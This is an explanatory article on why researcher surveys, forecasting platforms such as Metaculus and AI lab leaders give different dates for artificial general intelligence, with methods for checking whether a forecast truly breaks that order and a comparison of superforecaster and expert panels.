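# Exceptions to the usual order of AGI forecasts by researchers, forecasting platforms and lab leaders

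## The usual order of AGI forecasts and the explanations offered for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters do not agree on a more exact definition, and their dates depend partly on which one they use. Three groups supply most of the dates that journalists and policy analysts cite. Researchers who publish on AI answer occasional surveys. Forecasting platforms are websites that pool many people's predictions on questions with written criteria, and their members can revise their estimates at any time. Lab leaders, meaning the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of organisations that build advanced AI, mostly give their dates in public remarks.

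Researcher surveys usually give the latest dates for AGI, forecasting platforms give earlier ones, and lab leaders give the earliest. Some forecasts break this order. These exceptions can help explain what produces it, because the rival explanations imply that exceptions should occur in different places.

### The researcher surveys

The longest-running surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The team invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. For the newest round, the team sent invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six such venues in 2023, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. It received 2,052 responses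 (about 10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results appeared only in September 2026.

AI Impacts asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when every occupation could be fully automated, whether or not employers have replaced anyone. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some respondents get the HLMI question and others the question on full automation, and that the form of the question also varies. In the "fixed-years" form, respondents give the probability that the milestone will have arrived within a stated number of years. In the "fixed-probabilities" form, they give the number of years until the probability reaches a stated level. The headline date, which assumes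 that science continues without major disruption, is the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

For HLMI that date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the answers from December 2024. Part of the steep fall after 2022 could come from a change in the sample, since AI Impacts went from two publication venues to six between those rounds. The date for full automation of labour is far later in every round. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues give 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier, and Portfolio reports 2098 for the newest round. A writer can therefore use the same survey to make the researchers look sceptical by quoting 2098 or alarmed by quoting 2042.

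### The platform questions

The most quoted platform forecasts come from Metaculus, which has two main AGI questions. Both concern a single unified software system, so a collection of special-purpose programs would not count.

The weak AGI question, whose text Metaculus (2023) introduces with a complaint about the "stunning diversity of opinion" in expert surveys, asks for the first "weakly general" system. Such a system has to do four things:

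- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) of the kind once set for the silver Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reading;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
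- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The general AI question requires a harder Turing test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, describes a two-hour test in which judges may send images and audio as well as text, and try to expose the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a complex model car from human-readable instructions when equipped with suitable robotic hardware. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

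On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of August 2028 for the weak question (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the general one (about 1,900). The median for the general question has moved in both directions. Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed April 2030 in a copy from February 2025. By the end of October 2025 the page, which credits the question to Anthony (2020), showed June 2033, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from October 2028 to June 2045. The median therefore moved more than three years later during 2025, a period when many people assume that all timelines were shrinking. A March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki showed September 2032.

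### The lab leaders

Lab leaders' dates are harder to tabulate because they seldom come with a probability or a written test for AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, summarises AI company leaders as expecting AGI in two to five years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes leaders at frontier laboratories among those who place AGI one to four years away. Language models drafted the report's text under human direction and review.

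The target varies widely between individual statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to an October 2025 TechCrunch headline on Anthony's question page. Such a system might fail the Metaculus criteria on robotics but still count as AGI for many people. In September 2026, Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had hinted that the company's new model Astra might begin the AGI era, which would put the date in the present.

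| Group | Milestone | When the forecasters answered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published researchers (AI Impacts) | Full automation of labour | December 2024 | 2098 (median) |
| Published researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 (median) |
| Published researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 (median) |
| Metaculus forecasters | General AI question | July 2026 | October 2032 (median) |
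| Metaculus forecasters | Weak AGI question | July 2026 | August 2028 (median) |
| Lab leaders (Sarma and colleagues) | AGI, each leader's own sense | Early 2026 | About 2027 to 2030 (range, no probability) |

Researchers' forecasts are clearly later than those of platforms and lab leaders. The gap between platforms and lab leaders is less clear, because the median for the weak AGI question falls within the leaders' range and only the general question clearly places Metaculus between the leaders and the researchers. 80,000 Hours compares the groups at a lower threshold, the year by which each gives AGI a 25% chance, and finds the same order with narrower gaps. That year is 2026 for company leaders and 2027 for Metaculus, both as of January 2025, and about 2032 for the researchers in the 2023 survey.

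### Explanations that start from the forecasters

Writers have offered seven explanations for the order, and most combine several of them. It helps to consider each one separately, because only then does it lead to a prediction that the others don't. Four of the explanations concern the people who make the forecasts.

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to found or run an AI company than people who think it is a century away, so early dates among lab leaders may reflect **selection into the group**. 80,000 Hours calls company leaders "obviously selected to be bullish on AI" and suspects a milder effect on Metaculus, where the people who answer AGI questions seem unusually interested in AI. People who survey researchers have a similar complaint. TIME's 2024 profile *Katja Grace* reports her view that the loudest researchers give a different picture from the field as a whole. Tech Brew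 (2025) quotes another survey team's objection that "the loud voices of a few powerful people", including company heads, drown out the range of opinion among researchers.

If selection alone explains the order, dates should depend on how people entered a group, and their occupation should matter little. Forecasters recruited for their record on elections and wars should give later dates than volunteers who seek out AI questions, although both do the same kind of work. Academics who chose to work on AGI should give dates similar to those of lab leaders. Selection could also affect who answers a survey, since nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. Sandkühler and colleagues looked for such bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could check only observable traits, and people with strong opinions about AGI may still have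 been more willing to answer.

Outsiders are quickest to cite the **commercial incentive**. An early date helps a company raise money, recruit staff and attract attention, and 80,000 Hours lists company leaders' wish to promote their own work and raise funding among its reasons for discounting what they say. Some insiders accept the suspicion. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of an interview to be wary because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

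If incentives alone explained the forecasts, leaders who do not profit from early dates would give late ones. So would a founder who tells investors that today's methods will fail, since such a founder profits from scepticism. Leaders would also be more cautious in private than in public, but some testimony contradicts this. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this is "not a marketing stunt". He also said, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that executives choose milder words for the press than they use privately. He is only one witness, and he was talking more about danger than about dates.

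The leaders' record is sometimes cited as evidence too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions, lists three of their forecasts as missed: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Three forecasts picked for their prominence are a poor sample, and salesmanship, selection for optimism or ordinary overconfidence could each explain why they were too early.

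A more charitable explanation for the same early dates is **inside knowledge**. Lab leaders see systems months before the public does. 80,000 Hours, though suspicious of them, says they have the best view of the next generation of models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. The survey sample may have too little of this knowledge. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts team thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues where the team finds names.

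If inside knowledge explains the early dates, everyone with access should give them, whatever their rank or pay, and should keep them for a while after leaving. Outsiders should move to earlier dates after a delay, once they can use the systems themselves. The researchers' HLMI date moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, on either side of ChatGPT's release, which fits this explanation. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports a gap that also fits. In August 2026, 91% of 1,334 Anthropic employees expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 American adults. But selection would explain that gap just as well, since people who doubt AI are less likely to apply to Anthropic. A cleaner test would compare people with equal access. Sarma and colleagues say that people in the same organisation, with similar training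 and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, which counts against the view that access determines their forecasts.

Another explanation is **forecasting habits**. Skilled forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often comparable things have happened, and adjust from there. The base rate for machines overtaking people at everything is zero, and technologies tend to spread slowly, so this habit tends to produce late dates. If this explanation is right, forecasters with good records should give later dates than AI specialists, even after being briefed on the technology, and they should be just as slow to predict other unprecedented events.

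This explains why platforms' forecasts are later than lab leaders', but it does not obviously explain why researchers' are later still, since few researchers have any training in forecasting. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi writes that the researchers who answered in 2023 seem to him to assume that change will continue at a normal pace, which could explain their later dates. If so, their forecasts for narrow tasks should also have been too late, and 80,000 Hours gives an example. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, but systems could arguably do it by 2023 and certainly by 2024. 80,000 Hours also doubts that expertise in AI research or in forecasting carries over to predicting AGI. Publishing on a certain type of algorithm does not make someone a good judge of trends across the field, and accuracy about next year's politics may not extend to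 a radically new event decades away.

### Explanations that start from the question

The remaining explanations would leave the three groups with much less to disagree about.

The most obvious possible explanation is that the forecasts refer to different milestones. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which they describe as close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter. HLMI requires systems that can do every task. Someone could consistently expect the former in 2030 and HLMI in 2042, but a table listing those dates side by side would make them look like a disagreement. The Metaculus criteria fit neither definition well. 80,000 Hours considers the general AI question too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and also too lenient, because a system could meet every condition and still be unable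 to do most remote jobs.

If the order arises because the groups date different milestones, it should disappear when all three date the same one. A single group's dates should also spread widely when its members date several milestones. Forecasts for the two Metaculus questions are about four years apart, which is some evidence for this. Sarma and colleagues accept that definitions drive some of the disagreement but say a substantial part remains when definitions and information are held constant, so they would not expect the order to disappear entirely.

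**Question wording** can change a forecast date even when the milestone stays the same. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect of framing within one definition at 10 to 15 years. The newest HLMI median and the median of Metaculus's general AI question are about ten years apart, so wording could in principle account for the whole gap. If this explanation is right, dates should shift when a survey team gives comparable respondents different forms of a question, and a platform's dates should move towards those of AI Impacts if its members answer in the AI Impacts format.

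Survey forecasts put full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, calls the two concepts similar and admits that leaving the full-automation answers out of the headline figure biases it. 80,000 Hours cannot see why automating all occupations should take so much longer than automating all tasks, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. It wonders whether respondents were picturing jobs such as the priesthood or not thinking carefully. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey asks only when occupations could be automated. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap does not show that any individual was inconsistent.

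The last possible explanation is the **age of the answers**. A survey records opinion in one month but circulates for years, while Metaculus forecasters can respond to news the same day. The newest AI Impacts answers were about 21 months old when they were published. 80,000 Hours thought that the researchers surveyed in 2023 would probably give earlier dates if asked again in 2025, and the forecast from the December 2024 round was indeed five years earlier than the one before.

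If this explanation is right, the groups' forecasts should converge when compared in the same month, and each new survey should land closer to where the platforms already were. The two forecasts closest in time are the researchers' 2042, from December 2024, and the April 2030 that Metaculus showed for its general AI question in February 2025, which are about 12 years apart. The explanation also holds only if people keep moving their dates earlier, since otherwise older answers would not be too late. On Metaculus, dates moved later for most of 2025.

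## How to check whether a forecast really breaks the order

A forecast breaks the usual order only if it changes a group's place in it, for example if a lab leader expects AGI later than the platforms do, or a panel of researchers expects it earlier. Many forecasts appear to do this only because someone has compared answers to two different questions. The six checks below catch the most common mismatches.

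Deciding which of two forecasts is later is easier than measuring the years between them, because the forecasts don't have to match in every respect. Suppose a panel gives a later date than a platform, even though the panel's question was more lenient. Had the panel answered the platform's stricter question, its date would be later still, so the mismatch doesn't change which forecast is later. A mismatch matters only when correcting it could restore the usual order.

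### The milestone

The first check is whether both forecasts are for the same milestone, since people who date different milestones may not disagree. Forecasts for different milestones usually can't be compared, but they sometimes can if any system able to pass a hard test could also pass an easy one. The easy milestone then cannot arrive after the hard one, so a consistent forecaster will not give it a later median date (the year by which the chance reaches 50%). If one group dates the easy milestone later than another group dates the hard one, the first group has the later forecast, because its own date for the hard milestone would have to be at least as late. A later date for the harder milestone doesn't show that a group's forecast is later, since the extra difficulty could explain it.

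Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes a real exception. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, included experts and superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question was about a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar ranks these criteria as harder than those of Metaculus's weak AGI question and easier than those of its general AI question, which also requires robotics. The superforecasters' median was 2060. Metaculus's forecast for the general question was 2040 on the day the tournament closed, so the superforecasters gave a later date for an easier milestone.

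If the XPT forecasters had said 2035, nobody could have told whether they expected the milestone earlier or later than Metaculus forecasters did. Metaculus then showed 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the general one, and its forecasters' date for the XPT milestone could have fallen anywhere in between. The criteria are also not perfectly nested, because the general question does not include Montezuma's Revenge. That one Atari game probably doesn't account for a 20-year gap, but it could have accounted for a gap of two or three years.

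The argument also assumes that a group's answers are consistent. This is doubtful because the researchers' dates for HLMI and full automation of labour are decades apart. The comparison is safest when two questions share most of their wording and differ in one or two requirements.

The same milestone can get different dates when the form of the question changes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years in the fixed-probabilities form and within 34 years in the fixed-years form. They average the two and do not know which is more accurate. Their combined figure was 24 years, so a poll that used only the fixed-probabilities form could come out about seven years earlier even if its respondents held the same opinions.

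### The percentile

A forecaster who is unsure has no single date. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The blogger would sound like a lab leader if quoted only on 2027, and like a typical survey respondent if quoted only on 2045. A group's forecasts can span even more years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107.

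The error to look for is a comparison between one group's 25% date and another's 50% date. The 2023 AI Impacts survey and the Metaculus general AI question, as 80,000 Hours reports them, show how much the choice of percentile matters:

| Group | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Published researchers, October 2023 | About 2032 | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |
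| Gap | About 3 years | 14 years |

The gap grows because the researchers' forecast is more spread out, with 15 years between its two dates compared with four for Metaculus. Metaculus is earlier at both percentiles, so the choice of percentile changes the size of the gap but not the order. Comparing the researchers' 25% date, 2032, with Metaculus's 50% date, 2033, reverses the order and makes it look as if researchers expect AGI sooner.

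A wide forecast can also give an earlier date than a narrow one at low probabilities, even if its median is later. The researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. Metaculus's 10% date must fall before its 25% date of 2029, but that doesn't show whether it falls before 2027. Anyone claiming an exception should therefore say which percentile it holds for.

The same group can also look later if pollsters report its mean answer instead of its median. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that asked for the year in which the probability of human-level machine intelligence would reach 50%. In one of their groups the median answer was 2048 and the mean was 2092. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the mean far beyond the median. AI Impacts instead fits a probability curve to each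 person's answers and averages the curves to get its combined forecast.

### The condition

Some dates apply only if AGI arrives at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts give a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 2050 date is therefore a conditional median, but it is easy to mistake for an ordinary one because the institute's heading describes it as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050".

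To turn it into an ordinary median, we have to bring back the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100:

chance by a given year = 0.8 × chance by that year if AGI arrives before 2100

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. If the chance rises evenly over those 15 years, the unconditional median is about 2057. The same calculation moves the 25% date only from 2039 to about 2042, because removing the condition delays later percentiles more. A group that gave AGI less than a 50% chance before 2100 would have no unconditional median this century, however early its conditional median was.

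The result is only approximate because the 80% and the three dates are separate group medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 90%, 80% and 40% chance before 2100, with conditional medians of 2040, 2050 and 2060 respectively. If each one's conditional chance rises evenly from 50% to 75% over 15 years, their unconditional medians are about 2043, about 2057 and some time after 2100, so the middle one is about 2057. If the 90% panelist instead gives 2050, the 80% panelist 2060 and the 40% panelist 2040, the middle one becomes about 2067, although the group medians are still 80% and 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals, so this is a practical concern. An exact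 conversion would calculate each panelist's unconditional median first and then take the median of those.

To place a forecast in the order, it is often enough to know that no one's unconditional median can be earlier than their conditional one. The group's unconditional median can't be earlier than its conditional one either, however its members' probabilities and dates pair up. The LEAP superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so even without their other percentiles, their unconditional median must be 2047 or later.

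Pollsters can also impose this kind of condition on a median, without saying so, by leaving out people who answer "never". Grace and colleagues kept those people in and entered their answer as 100 million years.

The HLMI forecasts are also conditional, since the question assumes undisrupted science. They can't be converted to unconditional dates because the survey has no question about how likely disruption is. But wars and collapses would mostly delay AGI, so the researchers' unconditional dates would probably be later than the published ones. The condition therefore cannot explain why researchers give the latest dates, though it could make their dates look too early in a close comparison.

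### The date of asking

Forecasts need to come from about the same month to be comparable, because forecasters change their views over time. The XPT forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar compares their forecast of 2060 with Metaculus's forecast from the same day and finds a gap of 20 years. Against the 2033 that Metaculus showed in February 2026, the gap would be 27 years, but the extra seven years would reflect only what Metaculus forecasters had learned since.

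The superforecasters' dates are later in both comparisons, but a forecast with a smaller gap could change its place in the order. The researchers' HLMI date moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024, so two polls taken 14 months apart can differ by that much even if their respondents would have given similar answers at the same time. An older forecast can also look too early, as Metaculus's did after its dates moved later during 2025.

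Publication dates are a poor guide to when forecasts were made, as the long delay before the newest AI Impacts results shows. Summary tables often combine forecasts from different years. The table in 80,000 Hours includes forecasts from 2022 to January 2025, although the article's text has newer Metaculus figures. Forecasts given as a number of years from now also need a date. When a lab leader said "two to five years" in January 2025, that meant 2027 to 2030, but the same phrase repeated later refers to a later period.

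### Remarks without a probability

Lab leaders tend to say that AGI will "probably" come by some date, or that it is at least ten years away. Such a remark can still put a limit on the speaker's median. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Sam Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029. If "probably" means more likely than not, his median is before that date. A speaker who says "at least ten years" presumably thinks AGI has less than an even chance of arriving within ten years, so their median is more than ten years away.

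A limit of this kind shows which forecast is earlier only if the other group's median falls in the range the limit rules out. The table applies this test to three remarks, the first two dated October 2026. It ignores differences in milestone.

| Remark | Speaker's median | Compared with the weak AGI question (August 2028) | Compared with the general AI question (October 2032) | Compared with the researchers' HLMI date (2042) |
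|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not in the next five years" | After October 2031 | Later | Undecided | Undecided |
| "At least ten years" | After October 2036 | Later | Later | Undecided |
| "Probably" before January 2029 | Before January 2029 | Undecided | Earlier | Earlier |

A lab leader who says AGI is "at least ten years" away therefore expects it later than Metaculus does, but may expect it earlier or later than the researchers do. Only a statement that AGI will arrive after 2042 would show that the leader expects it later than the researchers do.

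This check's weak point is that it treats a confident statement as a probability above 50%. After the XPT, its organisers asked participants about AGI in two ways, and Hadshar reports both results. About 36% of the experts gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 61% agreed that it "will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. The figures for superforecasters were 26% and 38%. Two extra years cannot plausibly explain these differences, so some people evidently agree that something will happen while giving it less than an even chance. A forecast inferred from a remark should therefore break the order by several years before it counts as an exception.

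Assigning a more exact probability is even riskier. 80,000 Hours converts company leaders' estimate of two to five years into a 25% chance by 2026 without explaining how.

Percentages in a poll may also not be probabilities. In a Cybernews poll described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), researchers chose time bands, so the results show how many people picked each band but not how sure they were. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a similar problem with an earlier LEAP question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. Someone who thinks 30% of them will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure.

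### Who answered, and how many

A surprising date from a few people is weak evidence that a whole profession has changed place in the usual order, so it matters how many people answered the particular question. The XPT had 169 participants, but only nine AI specialists gave a date for its advanced-AI question. Their median was 2046. If nine people are a random sample of a larger group, the usual 95% confidence range for that group's median runs from the second-lowest of their answers to the second-highest, which is nearly the whole spread. The nine specialists' answers also moved further apart during the tournament. The standard deviation of their median dates rose by about 35%, while that of the superforecasters fell by about 38%.

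Large surveys also lose respondents on individual questions, though the loss is less serious. Of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,714 contributed to the HLMI date and 774 to the date for full automation.

A large sample can still mislead if it contains an unusual mix of people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at frontier laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff about explosive growth scenarios. Such scepticism is not the same as a later forecast for AGI, and 25 interviews cannot establish how large the divide is. Still, the difference is a reason to check whether a poll's respondents came from laboratories or universities.

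Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. That is about the size of the gap between the newest HLMI median and Metaculus's general AI question, so a poll drawn mainly from Asian universities could put researchers level with the platform even if researchers' views overall had not changed. They also found that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. The shortage of highly cited researchers probably doesn't skew the HLMI date, because neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on it.

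## Superforecaster panels compared with AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice put superforecasters and AI experts on one panel and asked them the same questions in the same weeks, first in the XPT and then in LEAP. Comparisons within such a panel pass most of the checks above because everyone answers for the same milestone, percentile, condition and date. In the XPT in 2022, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 14 years later than the AI specialists', which reverses the usual order of skilled forecasters expecting AGI earlier than AI researchers do. LEAP followed the usual order in spring 2026, when the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

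*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the people the institute counts as superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy during a year of a tournament organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The others qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasting. Their track record is therefore mainly in short-term political and economic forecasts.

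### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included specialists in AI, existential risk in general, and fields such as nuclear weapons and biological risk. Over four stages, participants discussed their forecasts with teammates and revised them, and each team wrote up its main arguments.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2060 to reward accuracy, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-run questions, which paid participants more for predicting what other capable forecasters would answer. The hope is that people who can't see each other's answers will do best by working out what is true, but the method could also push them towards whatever they expect their peers to think. The organisers gave separate prizes for well-argued rationales.

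Two of the questions bear on AGI. The first asked when a single system would pass the XPT's four tests, from the two-hour Turing test to Montezuma's Revenge, and be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The second asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a certain year that AGI exists. This question avoids defining AGI by leaving the decision to Bostrom. Hadshar gives the median answers.

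| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: 5% chance by | 2035 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Advanced AI: 50% chance by | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI: 95% chance by | 2120 | 2097 | 2100 |
| People who answered | 32 to 34 | 23 to 24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
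| People who answered | 27 to 32 | 12 to 15 | 5 |

If the chance in the Bostrom answers rises evenly between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2055 for the AI specialists and about 2077 for the superforecasters. That assumption is crude, but these estimates suggest a gap at least as large as the one for advanced AI.

The teams' write-ups record the arguments but not which ones came from superforecasters. One team attributed its disagreement to how much weight members gave to the last year or two. Members who forecast early dates extrapolated from the newest models, while the others pointed to some 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI. Several teams doubted that larger models alone would be enough, or expected the last part of the problem to be the hardest. One team thought it might be wise to defer somewhat to Metaculus because of its record, while some participants thought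 Metaculus was too optimistic about AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan in which experts would supply knowledge, superforecasters would supply judgement, and months of discussion would bring their views closer together. The views mostly didn't converge, and Hadshar reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. The AI specialists also didn't converge among themselves. On the Bostrom question, the spread of their answers roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by about 42%.

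### How solid the 2022 gap is

Very few AI specialists answered either question, but the wider group of experts also gave 2046 for advanced AI, which makes a fluke less likely. Around 15 of the 23 or 24 people in that wider group were not AI specialists, though. Their answers are therefore evidence that superforecasters gave later dates than people who study catastrophic risks, but weaker evidence of the same gap with people who work on AI.

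Many more participants answered a follow-up survey that the organisers sent between November 2022 and February 2023. The respondents were 78 superforecasters and 59 experts, including 23 AI specialists. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and the median AI specialist 20%. The superforecasters were again more sceptical, but the gap was only 7 percentage points, compared with about 25 on the Bostrom question for 2050.

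The smaller gap doesn't show that the larger one was an error, because the follow-up used a different definition and a different year, offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork. It does show how much the definition matters. The AI specialists gave this kind of AGI a 20% chance by 2070, so their median date for it must be later than 2070, more than 24 years after their date for advanced AI. Changing the definition moved their date by more than the 14 years that separated them from the superforecasters.

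One question, whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, appeared in both the tournament and the follow-up. It is the clearest example of why small samples need caution. The five AI specialists who answered during the tournament gave a median probability of 25%, while the 23 who answered in the follow-up gave 5%. The superforecasters' median hardly moved, from 2.75% to 3%, so the gap between the groups fell from about 22 points to 2. Because the question concerns growth, the gap in AGI dates might not have shrunk as much with more specialists, but it could have.

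Even in the larger sample, some answers were inconsistent. The AI specialists gave "transformative AI" a 15% chance by 2070, but they gave the burst of growth that the survey used to define it only a 5% chance by 2100. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake by a smaller margin, giving 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

The superforecasters were the more sceptical group on every version of the question, so the direction of the 2022 difference looks fairly reliable, but the 14-year figure looks much less so.

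### Where the superforecasters stood in the 2022 order

The XPT question's criteria for AGI were weaker than those of Metaculus's general AI question, although some summaries say it used Metaculus's definition. Weaker criteria should be met sooner, so the superforecasters' date, 20 years later than Metaculus's, is a stronger exception to the usual order. The AI specialists' date of 2046 was also later than Metaculus's 2040, as the usual order would suggest.

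The superforecasters may also have expected AGI later than AI researchers at large did. The 2022 AI Impacts survey gave 2059 for HLMI, and at least one XPT team quoted that figure in its write-up. HLMI is mostly a harder milestone than the XPT's, so the nearly equal dates suggest that the superforecasters expected slower progress than the researchers did.

That comparison is less secure than the one with Metaculus. The two dates are only a year apart, so it depends on HLMI being harder to achieve. In one respect HLMI is easier, because a collection of specialised machines could satisfy its definition, whereas the XPT required a single system. The researchers also had to assume that science would continue undisrupted, while some XPT teams allowed for wars, economic downturns and catastrophes. The superforecasters probably expected comparable AI later than the researchers did, but by an unknown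 margin.

Hadshar reaches a similar conclusion indirectly, using Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could obtain that much. Superforecasters in the XPT forecast some of the model's inputs. If their answers replace Cotra's and her estimate of the required computing power stays the same, the model gives a 20% chance that enough computing power is available by 2050, compared with 46% in Cotra's original forecast. The median date becomes about 2080, compared with 2040 in her latest forecast at the time. If HLMI is harder than transformative AI, the superforecasters' date for HLMI would be later than 2080, whereas the surveys of machine-learning researchers that Hadshar cites have medians between 2060 and 2068.

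The argument depends on the superforecasters accepting the rest of Cotra's model, which they probably wouldn't. With their inputs, the model gives roughly a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked about transformative AI directly in the follow-up, they said 3.8%. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, but it is so large that the model is a poor guide to what the superforecasters believe.

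### Samotsvety, a forecasting group with early dates

Not all forecasters with strong records give late dates for AGI. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters who have done very well in forecasting competitions and were already interested in AI. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 the group gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. If the chance rises evenly between the first two dates, the median is about 2042. That is close to the forecast on Metaculus's general AI question a few months earlier, and 18 years before the XPT superforecasters' date for advanced AI.

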